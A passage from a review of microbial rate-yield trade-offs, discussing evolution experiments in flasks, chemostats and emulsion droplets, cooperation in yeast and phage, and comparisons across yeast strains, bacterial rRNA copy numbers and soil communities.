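Jasmin and Zeyl found that this correlation was not heritable and attribute it to the environment, although it looks like a trade-off between genotypes. If a researcher grows one clone in ten wells, and small differences in conditions make the cells in some wells grow faster but reach a lower final density, the ten measurements will show a negative correlation even though all the cells have the same genes. Such differences can also produce a pattern across 160 clones that seems genetic.

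This result weakens the case that faster genotypes have lower yields. The trends over time are still real changes in the yeast, but different mutations could have raised growth rate and lowered yield. The evidence for a constraint inside the cell remains, because a constraint is one reason small changes in conditions might move rate and yield in opposite directions.

The galactose experiment also tests the idea that crowding selects for efficiency. The yeast doubled only about 1.3 times a day, a dilution of about 2.5-fold, so each culture began the day at around two-fifths of its final density. At that density, a simple version of *r*- and *K*-selection would favour a higher *K*. Yet yield generally fell in these crowded cultures, where the cells still shared their food.

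### Equal speed, unequal yield

In *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism*, Cheng, O’Brien and colleagues (2019) evolved eight separate populations of *E. coli* on glucose for weeks, using an automated system that selected for fast growth. Growth rate rose from 0.7 per hour in the ancestor to between 0.95 and 1.10. Among the eight evolved strains, growth rate and yield were uncorrelated. Two strains differed by only 3 percent in growth rate but by 30 percent in yield.

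Acetate excretion ranged from 3.9 to 11.4 millimoles per gram of dry cells per hour and was unrelated to growth rate, although earlier work on single strains had led Cheng and colleagues to expect faster strains to excrete more. The ancestor excreted 3.9, so at least one of its descendants grew more than a third faster without excreting more. The researchers traced labelled carbon to see how metabolism differed between the two strains with similar growth rates. The higher-yielding strain took up less glucose, excreted less acetate and broke down more of its sugar completely.

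Cheng and colleagues call the overall pattern a two-dimensional trade-off. A single strain's yield falls when it grows faster on more accessible sugar, and yield also falls among the evolved strains as glucose uptake rises.

The relation between uptake and yield is partly arithmetic, because growth rate equals yield multiplied by uptake. Suppose two strains both grow at 1.0 per hour, but the first takes up 1.8 grams of glucose per gram of biomass per hour and the second takes up 2.34. Their yields must then be 0.56 and 0.43 grams of biomass per gram of glucose. The second strain's lower yield can be explained without any constraint inside the cell. The experiment also shows that evolution can produce nearly the same growth rate with very different rates of glucose uptake.

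Cheng and colleagues' model suggests that the strains' yields differ so much because the strains make different amounts of ATP for each oxygen atom they use and divide glucose differently between two of the cell's main pathways. Mutations in experiments this short mostly affect regulation and do not give cells new metabolic abilities, so the strains probably reached their different yields by using the same machinery differently.

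Selection may simply have had no reason to choose between them, much as yield drifted in Lin and colleagues' simulations of serial transfer.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the negative relation seen in fast-growing cells does not look like a fundamental constraint. They also cite earlier genetic engineering that nearly eliminated overflow metabolism without slowing *E. coli*. But their eight strains covered a narrow range of growth rates, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Close to the fastest possible growth, a tiny gain in speed might greatly reduce yield, and eight strains could still look uncorrelated. The results are strong evidence that fast growth doesn't require one particular level of waste, but weaker evidence that the fastest possible cell could also be the most efficient.

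### Faster and denser under an antibiotic

Reding-Roman, Hewlett and colleagues (2017), in *The unconstrained evolution of fast and efficient antibiotic-resistant bacterial genomes*, exposed *E. coli* to doxycycline, an antibiotic that slows protein production, at twice the lowest dose that normally stops growth. Every 12 hours they moved 1 percent of each culture to fresh medium with the drug, for about 60 generations. When they removed the drug, the evolved bacteria grew faster than their ancestor and reached a much higher density, which the researchers estimated at nearly three times the ancestor's.

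The bacteria adapted partly by gaining extra copies of the genes for a pump that expels the drug. Many had also lost a dormant virus from their chromosome. But the lag before growth roughly doubled, and the lost virus carried genes that help the cells withstand stress and form biofilms. The stress genes may hardly matter in a flask that receives food at regular intervals, but a longer lag could cancel the gain in growth rate where food comes and goes unpredictably.

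A second set of populations evolved in the same way without the drug. When the researchers grew all the strains without doxycycline, this second set had the highest growth rate but reached a lower final density than the drug-adapted bacteria. The results therefore show a trade-off between the two evolved types, but not between the drug-adapted bacteria and their ancestor, which grew more slowly and reached a lower density.

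Reding-Roman and colleagues calculated yield as the culture's final cloudiness divided by the glucose supplied. Their medium also contained amino acids, so a strain could have reached a higher density by using more of those, or by eating its own by-products, without converting glucose any better. They also estimated growth rate, final density and lag by fitting a single curve to each culture, so an error in one estimate can carry over to the others.

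A further experiment shows in more detail how rate and yield can improve together. Researchers compared laboratory *E. coli*, which has seven copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA (needed to build ribosomes), with strains that had two to six copies. Strains with fewer copies generally had higher yields, while growth rate often peaked at an intermediate number. For glucose concentrations from 0.5 to 2 mg per millilitre, the fitted peaks lay between four and just over five copies.

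Under those conditions, a strain with seven copies can improve in both rate and yield by losing two, because it had been building more ribosomal machinery than it could use well. Removing more copies raises yield further but slows growth. The same kind of mutation can therefore improve both rate and yield or trade rate for yield, depending on how many copies the strain starts with. At some other glucose concentrations, seven copies gave the fastest growth.

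### Final density can give the wrong answer

The amount of glucose also matters when researchers study a single strain. Reding-Roman and colleagues grew five strains of the yeast *Candida glabrata* at 14 glucose concentrations, and found that yield fell as the supply rose. They describe yield as

Y(G) = (Y_hi + Y_lo · pG) / (1 + pG),

where G is the glucose supplied, Y_hi the yield when glucose is very scarce, Y_lo the yield when it is abundant, and p a measure of how quickly yield falls between the two. Growth rate is yield multiplied by uptake, so

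μ(G) = Y(G) · V · G / (k + G),

where V is the maximum uptake rate and k the concentration at which uptake reaches half of it. The final density, K, is yield multiplied by the glucose supplied. The table gives an invented example with Y_hi = 0.5, Y_lo = 0.1, p = 1, V = 2 and k = 0.5.

| Glucose supplied (mg per ml) | Yield (mg per mg) | Final density, K (mg per ml) | Growth rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
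| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 0.24 |

Between 0.25 and 1 mg, growth rate rises as yield falls, which is a rate-yield trade-off. But final density also rises, so a researcher who uses it as a stand-in for yield will report that the strain has become both faster and more efficient. Above 1 mg, growth rate and yield both fall while final density keeps rising, so the same researcher will mistakenly report a trade-off.

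In both ranges, the mistake comes from comparing cultures that received different amounts of glucose. All four rows describe one genotype, so any trade-off in them is plastic.

### Efficient and wasteful cells in one chemostat

Chemostat experiments remove the daily cycle of plenty and starvation. Maharjan, Seeto and Ferenci (2006), in *Divergence and Redundancy of Transport and Metabolic Rate-Yield Strategies*, studied many isolates of *E. coli* from a single glucose-limited chemostat and found that their metabolism had diverged, despite the constant environment, rather than converging on one best balance of rate and yield. Some isolates had become inefficient, others efficient, and several combined features of both. Beardmore and colleagues' model of sharp and flat peaks is one attempt to explain how such different types could coexist.

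Types that coexist in a steady chemostat all grow at the dilution rate, so any "rate" that differs between them must be the rate of sugar uptake. Because they grow equally fast, the type that takes up more sugar has a lower yield by simple arithmetic, as with Cheng and colleagues' strains.

Velicer and Lenski (1999) compared bacterial adaptation to abundant and to scarce resources in *Evolutionary trade-offs under conditions of resource abundance and scarcity*. A population that evolved in a rich flask may grow poorly on dilute food because its adaptations to plenty were harmful there, or because it never had a chance to adapt to scarcity. Comparing it with a second population that evolved on dilute food from the same ancestor helps distinguish these explanations. But the study mainly concerns maximum growth rate and affinity, so a trade-off between performance under abundance and under scarcity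 would not establish one between growth rate and yield.

A turbidostat is better than a flask or a chemostat for studying growth rate alone. It adds medium at whatever rate keeps the culture equally cloudy, so it can select for maximum growth rate, as Rabbers and colleagues explain. The cells never run out of food, so a strain can't win by having a short lag after each transfer or by surviving starvation better.

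### Food that someone always replaces

These experiments can show which strain wins when all of them draw on the same food supply and the experimenter keeps renewing it. Under those conditions, growth rate rose in one experiment after another because selection acted on it. Yield changed less predictably. It fell in the haploid yeast, held steady or rose in *E. coli* when measured as biomass, and varied widely among Cheng and colleagues' equally fast strains.

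The daily transfer also protects a population from the consequences of wasting glucose, because each new flask contains as much as the last. A lower yield might seriously harm a population that had to find more food or survive until it arrived.

Researchers can try to select for yield by choosing which cultures continue. *Adaptive laboratory evolution enhances cell yield and lipid production of Chlorella sorokiniana* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single-celled green alga went through 12 transfers under three selection regimes and a random-selection control. Changes in cell yield did not differ significantly among the four treatments at either 15 or 25 °C. With 16 lines at each temperature, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Selection among cultures also has to overcome competition within each culture, where cells still share resources.

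Yield can still matter in other environments. Wortel and colleagues point out that in isolated places with limited food, the number of offspring matters more than speed. Researchers can test this by giving each founder a separate droplet of medium.

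## Experiments that divide the resource among small groups

In theory, an efficient strain should win when each founder has its own droplet. The first bacterium selected this way behaved largely as predicted, but later experiments with other microbes gave more complicated results.

### *Lactococcus* in droplets

*Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, can ferment glucose by homolactic fermentation, which makes mainly lactic acid and gains two ATP per glucose, or by mixed-acid fermentation, which excretes several products and gains three. It tends to use homolactic fermentation when sugar is plentiful and mixed-acid fermentation when sugar is scarce or growth is slow.

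*Experimental evolution and the adjustment of metabolic strategies in lactic acid bacteria* (Bachmann, Molenaar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, first published in 2013, in which their group selected *L. lactis* for yield. They grew the bacteria in emulsion droplets, each meant to hold one founder, and pooled the cells between rounds.

After repeated rounds, the researchers isolated a mutant that had changed from homolactic to mixed-acid fermentation. It produced more cells and more biomass than its ancestor but grew more slowly. It had a mutation that impaired its glucose uptake.

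The researchers then returned the mutant to ordinary serial transfer. Within 90 generations it had reverted to fast growth and homolactic fermentation, and a new mutation had made the same uptake system more active. In several cases, the cause was an insertion sequence, a short piece of mobile DNA, which had landed next to the transport genes and increased their expression.

The uptake mutation probably changed the type of fermentation indirectly. A cell that takes up glucose slowly may respond as if sugar were scarce, even when the droplet still has plenty, and so use the pathway that makes more ATP. If so, the mutant needed no new metabolic ability. The reversion also suggests that the slow strain had not simply collected harmful mutations, because one change in glucose transport could largely undo its adaptation to the droplets.

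McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, tested the same idea without waiting for new mutations, by mixing a fast strain of *L. lactis* with a slower, more efficient one that lacked a gene for making lactate. Growing the mixture in droplets enriched the efficient strain, as expected if it could keep the food it saved.

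### Evidence for a constraint

The 2013 experiment used several nearly genetically identical strains of *L. lactis*. The researchers compared the evolved strains and found an apparent Pareto front, a boundary along which no strain can grow faster without losing yield, or increase its yield without growing more slowly. This is evidence of a trade-off between genotypes as well as within a single genotype.

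Researchers also tested strains lacking the main gene for the enzyme that makes lactate. Serial transfer repeatedly selected mutants in which an insertion sequence had switched on a second gene with the same function. These mutants grew fast and made mostly lactate again. When the researchers deleted both genes, the bacteria grew no faster after up to 280 generations of serial transfer. Bachmann and colleagues take this as a sign that mixed-acid fermentation limits growth rate. However, the bacteria might still have evolved a way around the limit in a longer experiment, and losing both genes could slow growth for other reasons.

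The cause of the constraint is less clear. In one study that Bachmann and colleagues cite, the growth rate of *L. lactis* changed fourfold with only minor changes in the amounts of its proteins. The resources needed to make protein, which explain much of the trade-off in *E. coli*, therefore may not explain it in *L. lactis*. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that limited space for transporters in the cell membrane may matter more when food is scarce.

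### Why selection for yield takes longer

Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), in *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, point out that selection in droplets depends on the number of transfers, whereas a faster strain in a shared flask gains with every generation. A mutant that starts as one cell in a million and leaves 20 percent more cells per droplet would need about 76 transfers to make up half the population. An equally rare mutant that grows 20 percent faster in a shared flask would need about 15, with a hundredfold dilution at each transfer.

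Small droplets also protect efficient cells from fast mutants. According to Bachmann and colleagues, a full droplet in this system generally holds no more than 100 cells. If one division in a million produces a fast mutant, only about one droplet in 10,000 will contain one by the end of a round. The next dilution separates that mutant from the efficient cells around it. By diluting, the experimenter carries out the purification step that Kreft argued natural clusters would need.

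### *E. coli* keeps its acetate

Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, used the same method on *E. coli*, expecting that it might reduce acetate excretion. Their droplets were about 50 micrometres across, and each had enough glucose for five or six doublings. They put cells in only about one droplet in ten. Their cell density and droplet size imply that roughly 6 percent of occupied droplets had more than one founding cell.

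After 53 transfers, the researchers tested 90 isolates and studied one of them in detail. The table compares it with its ancestor.

| | Change from ancestor |
|---|---|
| Growth rate on glucose | 39% higher |
| Biomass, by four different measures | 9–13% higher |
| Cell volume | 11% lower |
| Number of cells | 23% higher |
| Acetate made per unit of glucose | No significant change |

The strain was both faster and more efficient, partly because its ancestor had a fault. On simple media, the ancestor, a standard laboratory strain, can't make enough of the pyrimidines it needs for DNA and RNA, and it excretes some of their unfinished precursors. The evolved strain had a deletion that relieves this problem, and its production of two of these precursors fell by 98 percent. As in the flask experiments, correcting a fault in the ancestor could improve both rate and yield.

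Smaller cells account for slightly more than half of the increase in cell number. Ten percent more biomass, divided into cells that are 11 percent smaller, gives about 24 percent more cells. The strain had a mutation in a gene linked to cell division, which may be why its cells were smaller. Selection in droplets acts on the number of cells, so smaller cells can help a strain as much as extra biomass does.

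The droplets did not select against acetate excretion, partly because *E. coli* can eat acetate. An emulsion keeps by-products, as well as sugar, in the droplet with the founder's descendants. They can eat the acetate once the glucose is gone, so they lose less by excreting it. *L. lactis* cannot do the same with its lactate.

*E. coli* cells also shrink while they grow on acetate. By the time the food runs out, their volume is less than half what it was during fast growth on glucose. A large cell can divide into two small ones without first doubling its biomass, so the number of cells rises faster than the biomass. When Rabbers and colleagues let cultures run out of nitrogen instead of carbon, the cells shrank much less.

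Their mathematical model also favours excreting some acetate and eating it later over respiring all the glucose at once. However, it defines fitness as the logarithm of the increase in cell number divided by the time taken to use up the food. Faster growth therefore raises fitness in the model, but it should bring no advantage in a droplet, where the cells have all night to use up the food.

One can use the model's own values to count cells without dividing by time. Let φ be the fraction of glucose that the cells turn into acetate. The number of cells produced is then proportional to

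88(1 − φ) + 80φ.

The first term is the number of cells made directly from glucose, and the second is the number made from acetate. In the model, a cell that diverts 20 percent of its glucose to acetate leaves about 2 percent fewer descendants than one that respires all of it. But the model omits the extra divisions that become possible as cells shrink, and these could easily reverse this small difference. The case for acetate excretion in droplets therefore depends more on the measured change in cell size than on the model.

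A fully respiring mutant could also have been present but too rare to find. A mutant that left 5 percent more cells per droplet would increase only about 13-fold relative to the other cells over 53 transfers. Rabbers and colleagues put their evolved strain through another 25 transfers and tested 15 more isolates, all of which still excreted acetate. This is stronger evidence against a large, readily available advantage for full respiration than against a small one.

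### When founders need each other

An efficient strain does best with a droplet to itself, but other forms of cooperation need more than one founder, so dividing the food too finely can harm them. Van Tatenhove-Pel, de Groot and colleagues studied this in *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding* (2021), using three strains of *L. lactis* in a medium containing lactose and milk protein.

The first strain breaks down lactose and releases glucose. The second lives on this glucose and breaks down milk protein into smaller molecules that the first can use. The third, which the researchers call a cheater, can eat lactose but needs the second strain to break down the protein, and it provides nothing to the other strains in return.

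With an average of 0.15 founders per droplet, the two cooperating strains increased relative to the cheater over three rounds, whereas the cheater outcompeted them in an undivided culture. In the droplets, cheaters rarely shared space with the strain they needed to grow.

The result changed when the cells could grow a little without help. In one version of the model, a full droplet holds 750 cells, a lone cheater can produce 150, and a lone cooperator can produce 75. At an average of 0.15 founders per droplet, about 93 percent of occupied droplets have only one founder. Cooperating partners do well when they share a droplet, but this happens too rarely to make up for the cheater's small advantage in the other droplets.

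In the model, the cooperators recovered when the average rose to between one and two founders per droplet. At an average of around ten, nearly every droplet contained both cooperating strains, and the cheaters could benefit too. The best number of founders per droplet therefore depends on the trait. Fewer is better for a strain that simply uses its own food efficiently, but these cross-feeding strains did best with a few founders together.

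### Two kinds of yeast, two meanings of cooperation

In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj (2006) grew two strains in competition that were genetically identical except in how they used glucose. One strain used it quickly but wastefully, as in fermentation, and the other used it more efficiently. Depending on how the environment varied in space and time, either one strain excluded the other or both persisted. MacLean and Gudelj attribute both outcomes to trade-offs between how fast and how efficiently the cells turned food into offspring, with intermediate products of metabolism playing a part.

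Both types can therefore persist without separate food supplies. Bachmann and colleagues cite this work to support the ethanol model's mechanism described earlier, in which a fermentation product slows the cells that make it more than it slows respiring cells.

*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) studied a different kind of cooperation in yeast. It compared yeast that secretes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, with yeast that does not. Non-producers use no resources to make the enzyme but can eat the sugars it releases. Unlike the strains in the 2006 experiment, these two did not differ in whether they fermented or respired.

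The researchers first checked that making the enzyme lowered fitness when there was no sucrose and helped a population grow when there was. In a chemostat without sucrose, non-producers had a 4 percent fitness advantage over producers. On agar plates with sucrose, a population of only producers reached 0.56 doublings per hour, compared with 0.46 for a population of only non-producers.

They then grew mixtures on sucrose plates until the sugar ran out. The final population was largest when both types were present. It was smaller with only producers, the supposed cooperators.

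The usual model of this kind of cooperation, the snowdrift game, predicts otherwise. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and costs c in effort. If both shovel, each gains b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gains b − c and the other gains b. If neither does, both gain nothing. When a fraction x of the population shovels and drivers meet at random, the average gain is

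(2b − c)(x − x²/2).

For a benefit larger than the cost, this rises all the way to x = 1, so the group does best when everyone cooperates.

MacLean and colleagues found that two assumptions of the game do not hold for yeast. In the game, every unit of food has the same value, but yeast turns glucose into cells less efficiently when glucose is abundant. Adding some non-producers can lower the local glucose concentration, so the population grows more slowly at times but gets more cells from the sugar. Yeast also adjusts its production of invertase to the glucose around it, not to the amount of sucrose left to split, so a population of producers can make more of the enzyme than it needs.

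This complicates the calculation for separate patches, which assumes that each strain has a fixed yield. Under that assumption, the population of a mixed patch falls between those the two strains would reach alone. In the yeast experiment, a cell's yield depended on its neighbours, and the mixture could reach a larger population than either strain alone, so removing the apparent cheats does not necessarily increase the population.

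Selection does not necessarily lead to the best mixture either. Each type had an advantage when it was rare, and the researchers estimated from the measurements that the two would balance at about 38 percent producers in well-mixed plates and 46 percent in poorly mixed ones. Their model predicts that a balanced population does better than one made up only of producers, but that a mixture with different proportions would be the most productive.

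### Migration between wells

If individuals can move between the groups in a divided population, that movement also affects the outcome. In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this by distributing *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it, among many small wells. The bacteria were the virus's shared resource.

"Rapacious" viruses displaced more "prudent" ones that shared the same bacteria, although the prudent viruses were more productive on their own. The prudent type came to dominate when the virus could move only locally, while rapacious viruses evolved when movement was unrestricted.

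A likely explanation is that local movement confines a rapacious virus to areas where it has already killed many of the bacteria. Unrestricted movement brings it to fresh bacteria and to wells where prudent viruses have left some alive. The wells were separate in both treatments, so the pattern of migration caused the difference in results.

Efficient *L. lactis* won in droplets even though the cells were thoroughly mixed between rounds. The mixing happened only after the food had run out, and the cells were then diluted enough that most founders got a new droplet to themselves. Migration is more dangerous to efficient types when newcomers can enter a patch that still has food.

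### Emulsions with whole communities

Microbiologists have also used droplets to grow species that fast growers usually crowd out. McCully and colleagues placed cells from human stool samples in double emulsions, in which each droplet of medium is enclosed in a shell of oil and suspended in a watery liquid. A standard cell sorter can sort these droplets individually. About 20 percent of the droplets held one cell and about 2 percent held two.

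The gut bacterium *Phascolarctobacterium faecium* rose from about 0.8 percent of the original community to 17.8 percent in the droplets, and it increased in all six replicates. *Methanobrevibacter smithii*, a methane-producing microbe, rose from about 0.4 percent to 6 percent on average and grew significantly in four of the six. The droplets mainly changed which species grew, and did not yield significantly more species than an ordinary shared culture in the same kind of medium.

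The increase does not show that these microbes use food more efficiently. Suppose nine-tenths of the other founders fail to grow in droplets and every remaining founder leaves the same number of descendants. *P. faecium* would then rise from 0.8 to about 7.5 percent with no advantage in yield. To separate efficiency from the ability to grow alone, one would need to measure how many cells each species makes from a known amount of food.

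Dijamentiuk, Mangavel and colleagues (2024), in *Serial cultures in invert emulsion and monophase systems for microbial community shaping and propagation*, followed communities for longer. They took bacteria from three samples of raw milk and grew them for ten 24-hour cycles, either in broth or in droplets surrounded by sunflower oil. The communities in broth settled into stable compositions after the first cycle or so, while those in droplets kept changing, sometimes dramatically. In one droplet community, one major group of bacteria made up most of the population through the eighth cycle, but another made up 99 percent by the tenth.

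Droplets helped the researchers isolate some less common bacteria but did not reliably preserve a diverse mixture. In some cycles, a single type almost completely dominated. In an earlier experiment with six species, which Dijamentiuk and colleagues cite, an emulsion preserved more diversity than a shared culture did, but the experiment lasted only one cycle.

The final populations were also about 2.5 to 140 times less dense in the emulsions than in broth, depending on the milk sample. If some droplets still had food after 24 hours, the transfers would have favoured fast growth as well as yield. Low density would also mean fewer founders in the next round, because the researchers transferred a fixed volume of culture. If the droplets were similar in size, the sparsest community would have had about 60 times fewer founders per droplet than the densest. Some of the swings in composition could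 therefore come from changes in the number of founders, and not only from competition between species.

### Partly private food

Few natural habitats divide food as cleanly as an emulsion does. Food and by-products spread, cells arrive from elsewhere, and slow growers may not have time to finish growing. Bachmann and colleagues note in their 2016 review that food in nature is often neither fully shared nor fully private.

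Distance between cells can make food partly private, even without walls to separate them. Some lactococci in milk secrete an enzyme that cuts milk protein into smaller molecules, which any nearby cell can absorb. In one culture serially transferred in milk, the DNA carrying the enzyme's gene disappeared within 300 generations, because cells without it could use food that others had released. When cells were sparse, less of this food reached other cells, so selection favoured the producers.

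*Biofilm cultivation facilitates coexistence and adaptive evolution in an industrial bacterial community* reports suggestive evidence from a less artificial setting. Researchers grew *L. lactis* in biofilms on beads for 14 days, or about 100 generations, and tested 83 isolates. Isolates that had shared beads with another species had an increased culture yield. But the researchers measured yield as a culture's maximum cloudiness, which can also change with cell size or clumping. The increase may also reflect adaptation to the other species, so it is weaker evidence for selection on efficiency than the reversible change in *L. lactis* between droplets and flasks.

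## Comparisons among strains, species and natural communities

Evolution experiments compare microbes with their recent ancestors in conditions a researcher chose. If fast growth generally reduces yield, growth rate and yield should also be negatively related among microbes that evolved elsewhere, such as yeasts from breweries and forests or bacteria from soil and seawater. Researchers have found negative relations, positive relations and no relation.

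### Ants and grasshoppers

In *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Spor, Wang and colleagues (2008) compared 12 strains of baker's yeast from 12 countries, four each from breweries, wineries and bakeries. They grew each strain in media with 0.25, 1 and 15 percent glucose and sampled the cultures hourly. They estimated growth rate, the maximum number of cells in the culture, average cell size, and how fast each cell was consuming glucose when half of it was gone.

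Within each medium, strains that consumed more glucose per cell had larger cells but fewer of them. Spor and colleagues called these strains "grasshoppers", after Aesop's fable, and the strains with small, numerous, slow-eating cells "ants". Some grasshoppers consumed glucose four times as fast as ants, but they grew no faster and produced about the same biomass or slightly more. The ants therefore had larger populations mainly because they divided a similar biomass into smaller cells. Three brewery strains and one bakery strain were grasshoppers in 1 percent glucose but ants in 15 percent.

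The researchers found a trade-off between glucose consumption rate and yield, measured as biomass per unit of glucose supplied, when they combined the results from the two low-glucose media (correlation −0.74). The trade-off disappeared when they added the results from the 15 percent medium, and they found no such correlation among strains within any single medium.

The trade-off in the low-glucose media is plastic, meaning that it comes from how the same strains respond to different media. The combined data include each of the 12 genotypes twice, once in 0.25 percent glucose and once in 1 percent. On average, cells consumed glucose faster in 1 percent glucose and had a lower yield. The results therefore form two clusters, and a line through both slopes downwards even if there is no trend within either cluster. Part of the difference in yield may not reflect wasteful metabolism. If another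 nutrient ran out before the glucose in the richer medium, dividing biomass by the glucose supplied would underestimate the yield.

Twelve strains are too few to rule out a modest genetic trade-off, because a correlation in a sample that small must be stronger than about −0.58 to be statistically significant. But the same strains showed a clear trade-off between cell number and cell size, with correlations from −0.65 to −0.96.

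Spor and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.64 between growth rate and carrying capacity across all three media, but final density is again a poor guide to yield. Cultures in 15 percent glucose grew more slowly than the others and reached about three times as many cells, but they had received 15 to 60 times as much sugar. Their yield was therefore also lower, at most about a fifth as many cells per gram of glucose supplied.

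### Forest yeasts that grow fast and waste little

The same group then studied a wider range of yeasts in *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* (Spor, Nidelet and colleagues, 2009). They grew 19 strains in 1 and 15 percent glucose, with enough nitrogen to make glucose the only limiting nutrient. The table gives average results for each habitat relative to the industrial strains.

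| Habitat | Number of strains | Growth rate during fermentation | Yield from fermentation | Cell size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fruit | 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| Human body | 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Laboratory | 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.76 |
| Forest | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.75 |

Faster-growing strains had higher yields. In each medium, growth rate accounted for at least 80 percent of the variation in yield, even after the researchers corrected for some strains being closely related.

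The size of the difference in yield is less certain. Spor and colleagues calculated biomass by multiplying cell number by cell size, and the sizes they used appear to be diameters in micrometres. If so, using volume would reduce the forest strains' advantage over the industrial strains from about threefold to twofold.

These yields also cover only fermentation. In 1 percent glucose, yeast then respires the ethanol it excreted, and strains with low fermentation yields grew faster at this stage. The experiment ended before the strains had used up the ethanol, so the industrial strains might have made up some of the difference if it had run longer.

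In 1 percent glucose, strains that consumed more sugar per cell had lower yields. These strains were compared in the same medium, so the result suggests a trade-off between genotypes. But the trade-off was between yield and consumption rather than growth rate, and the strains that consumed the most sugar per cell tended to grow slowly. In 15 percent glucose, the researchers found no relation between consumption and yield.

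The industrial strains may have been poorly suited to the laboratory medium, as the ancestor of Lenski's *E. coli* populations may have been. Selection on some other trait could also have produced the pattern. Spor and colleagues suggest that freezing favours small cells, which would affect yeasts that live through forest winters or that researchers store in freezers.

### Counting ribosomal genes

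Researchers comparing bacterial species often use how many copies of the ribosomal RNA genes a genome has as a stand-in for growth rate. Ribosomes contain this RNA as well as protein. A bacterial genome has between one and 15 copies of the genes, and extra copies help a cell build ribosomes quickly.

Klappenbach, Dunbar and Schmidt (2000), in *rRNA Operon Copy Number Reflects Ecological Strategies of Bacteria*, found that the number of rRNA operon copies correlates with how fast bacteria respond to new resources. Soil bacteria that appeared early on agar plates averaged 5.5 copies, compared with 1.4 for those that appeared late, according to BioNumbers' *Mean number of rRNA operons in early- and late-appearing soil bacterial isolates*. When a colony appears depends on lag as well as growth rate, so this result alone does not show that bacteria with more copies grow faster.

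In *Exploiting rRNA Operon Copy Number to Investigate Bacterial Reproductive Strategies*, Roller, Stoddard and Schmidt (2016) examined growth rate and efficiency together. *Comparative Genomics Reveal a Flagellar System, a Type VI Secretion System* reports their finding that maximum growth rate doubles when rRNA operon copy number doubles, while carbon use becomes less efficient as either increases. In the University of Michigan's *Horsepower versus fuel efficiency examined in bacterial genomes*, Schmidt compares this to the trade-off between power and efficiency in an engine.

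A rate-yield trade-off between species would predict this relation, but copy number is only a rough guide to growth rate. *Cell size, genome size, and maximum growth rate are near‐independent dimensions* cites studies in which copy number explains only 15 to 35 percent of the variation in maximum growth rate. It also describes a soil study in which copy number was unrelated to actual growth rates until the researchers added glucose.

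Bacteria with many copies also tend to have large genomes, which can support more ways of obtaining food. Muscarella and colleagues (2020) describe a prediction that such generalists are less efficient than specialists because they need more cellular machinery. If so, the relation between copy number and efficiency could partly reflect the extra machinery needed for a varied diet. However, if maximum growth rate and genome size are nearly independent, differences in genome size can't explain much of the relation between growth rate and efficiency.

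Better evidence for a direct effect comes from the *E. coli* strains described earlier, in which removing copies generally raised yield. Selection on copy number may also have acted on several traits at once. *Engineered ribosomal RNA operon copy-number variants of E. coli* concludes from competition experiments that rapid growth, quick adjustment to new food and efficient control of ribosome numbers all contribute to this selection.

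*Decreases in average bacterial community rRNA operon copy number during succession* (2016) reports that average copy number falls as communities develop in several kinds of ecosystem. This fits the idea that fast growers do best while a habitat is still open and slower ones replace them later. Slow growers may also be the majority in established communities. CBIOMES's *The Hidden Dominance of Slow-Growing Bacteria* describes an experiment whose results closely matched a model in which most organisms had low maximum growth rates. But neither copy number nor growth rate measures efficiency, since a slow microbe may also be wasteful.

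### Soil under the snow

In *The trade-off between growth rate and yield in microbial communities*, Lipson, Monson and colleagues (2009) estimated the growth rate and yield of microbes in soil from a high-altitude forest in the Colorado Rockies. Communities from under the winter snow grew faster and had lower yields than those from exposed soil in summer and autumn. Growth rate and yield were strongly negatively correlated across the samples.

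Such a change can greatly increase the amount of carbon dioxide that soil releases. If Y is the fraction of consumed carbon that becomes biomass and the rest is respired, each unit of biomass respires carbon at the rate

μ(1 − Y)/Y.

If growth rate doubles and yield falls from 0.6 to 0.4, respiration per unit of biomass rises 4.5-fold. In *Rate-yield tradeoffs and soil respiration in a high elevation forest*, Lipson suggests that the fast, inefficient winter community helps explain why the forest releases so much carbon dioxide in late winter. In the researchers' model of the forest, using the summer community's growth rates and yields all year gave a sixth of the annual microbial respiration that the winter values gave.

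The samples differed in species as well as in growth rate. Fast-growing, cold-adapted *Janthinobacterium* dominated the cultures from winter soil, while slower-growing *Burkholderia* and *Variovorax* dominated those from summer soil. Using chemicals that inhibit either bacteria or fungi, the researchers found that bacteria grew faster than fungi and had lower yields. A change in the balance between bacteria and fungi could therefore produce a negative correlation between rate and yield across samples, even if the two were unrelated within each group.

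The researchers measured growth in soil that they had supplied with food. These measurements show how a community can grow after food arrives, which may be very different from how it grows in undisturbed soil.

### What carbon use efficiency measures

In pure culture, a researcher knows which nutrient ran out and how much of it the cells consumed. In soil, the food is a mixture and the limiting nutrient is often unknown, so soil ecologists usually measure carbon use efficiency, the fraction of the carbon taken up that becomes biomass. They may supply food containing a rare carbon isotope and trace how much of it ends up in cells and how much in carbon dioxide. Aquatic ecologists use a similar measure, bacterial growth efficiency, which is new biomass divided by new biomass plus respiration.

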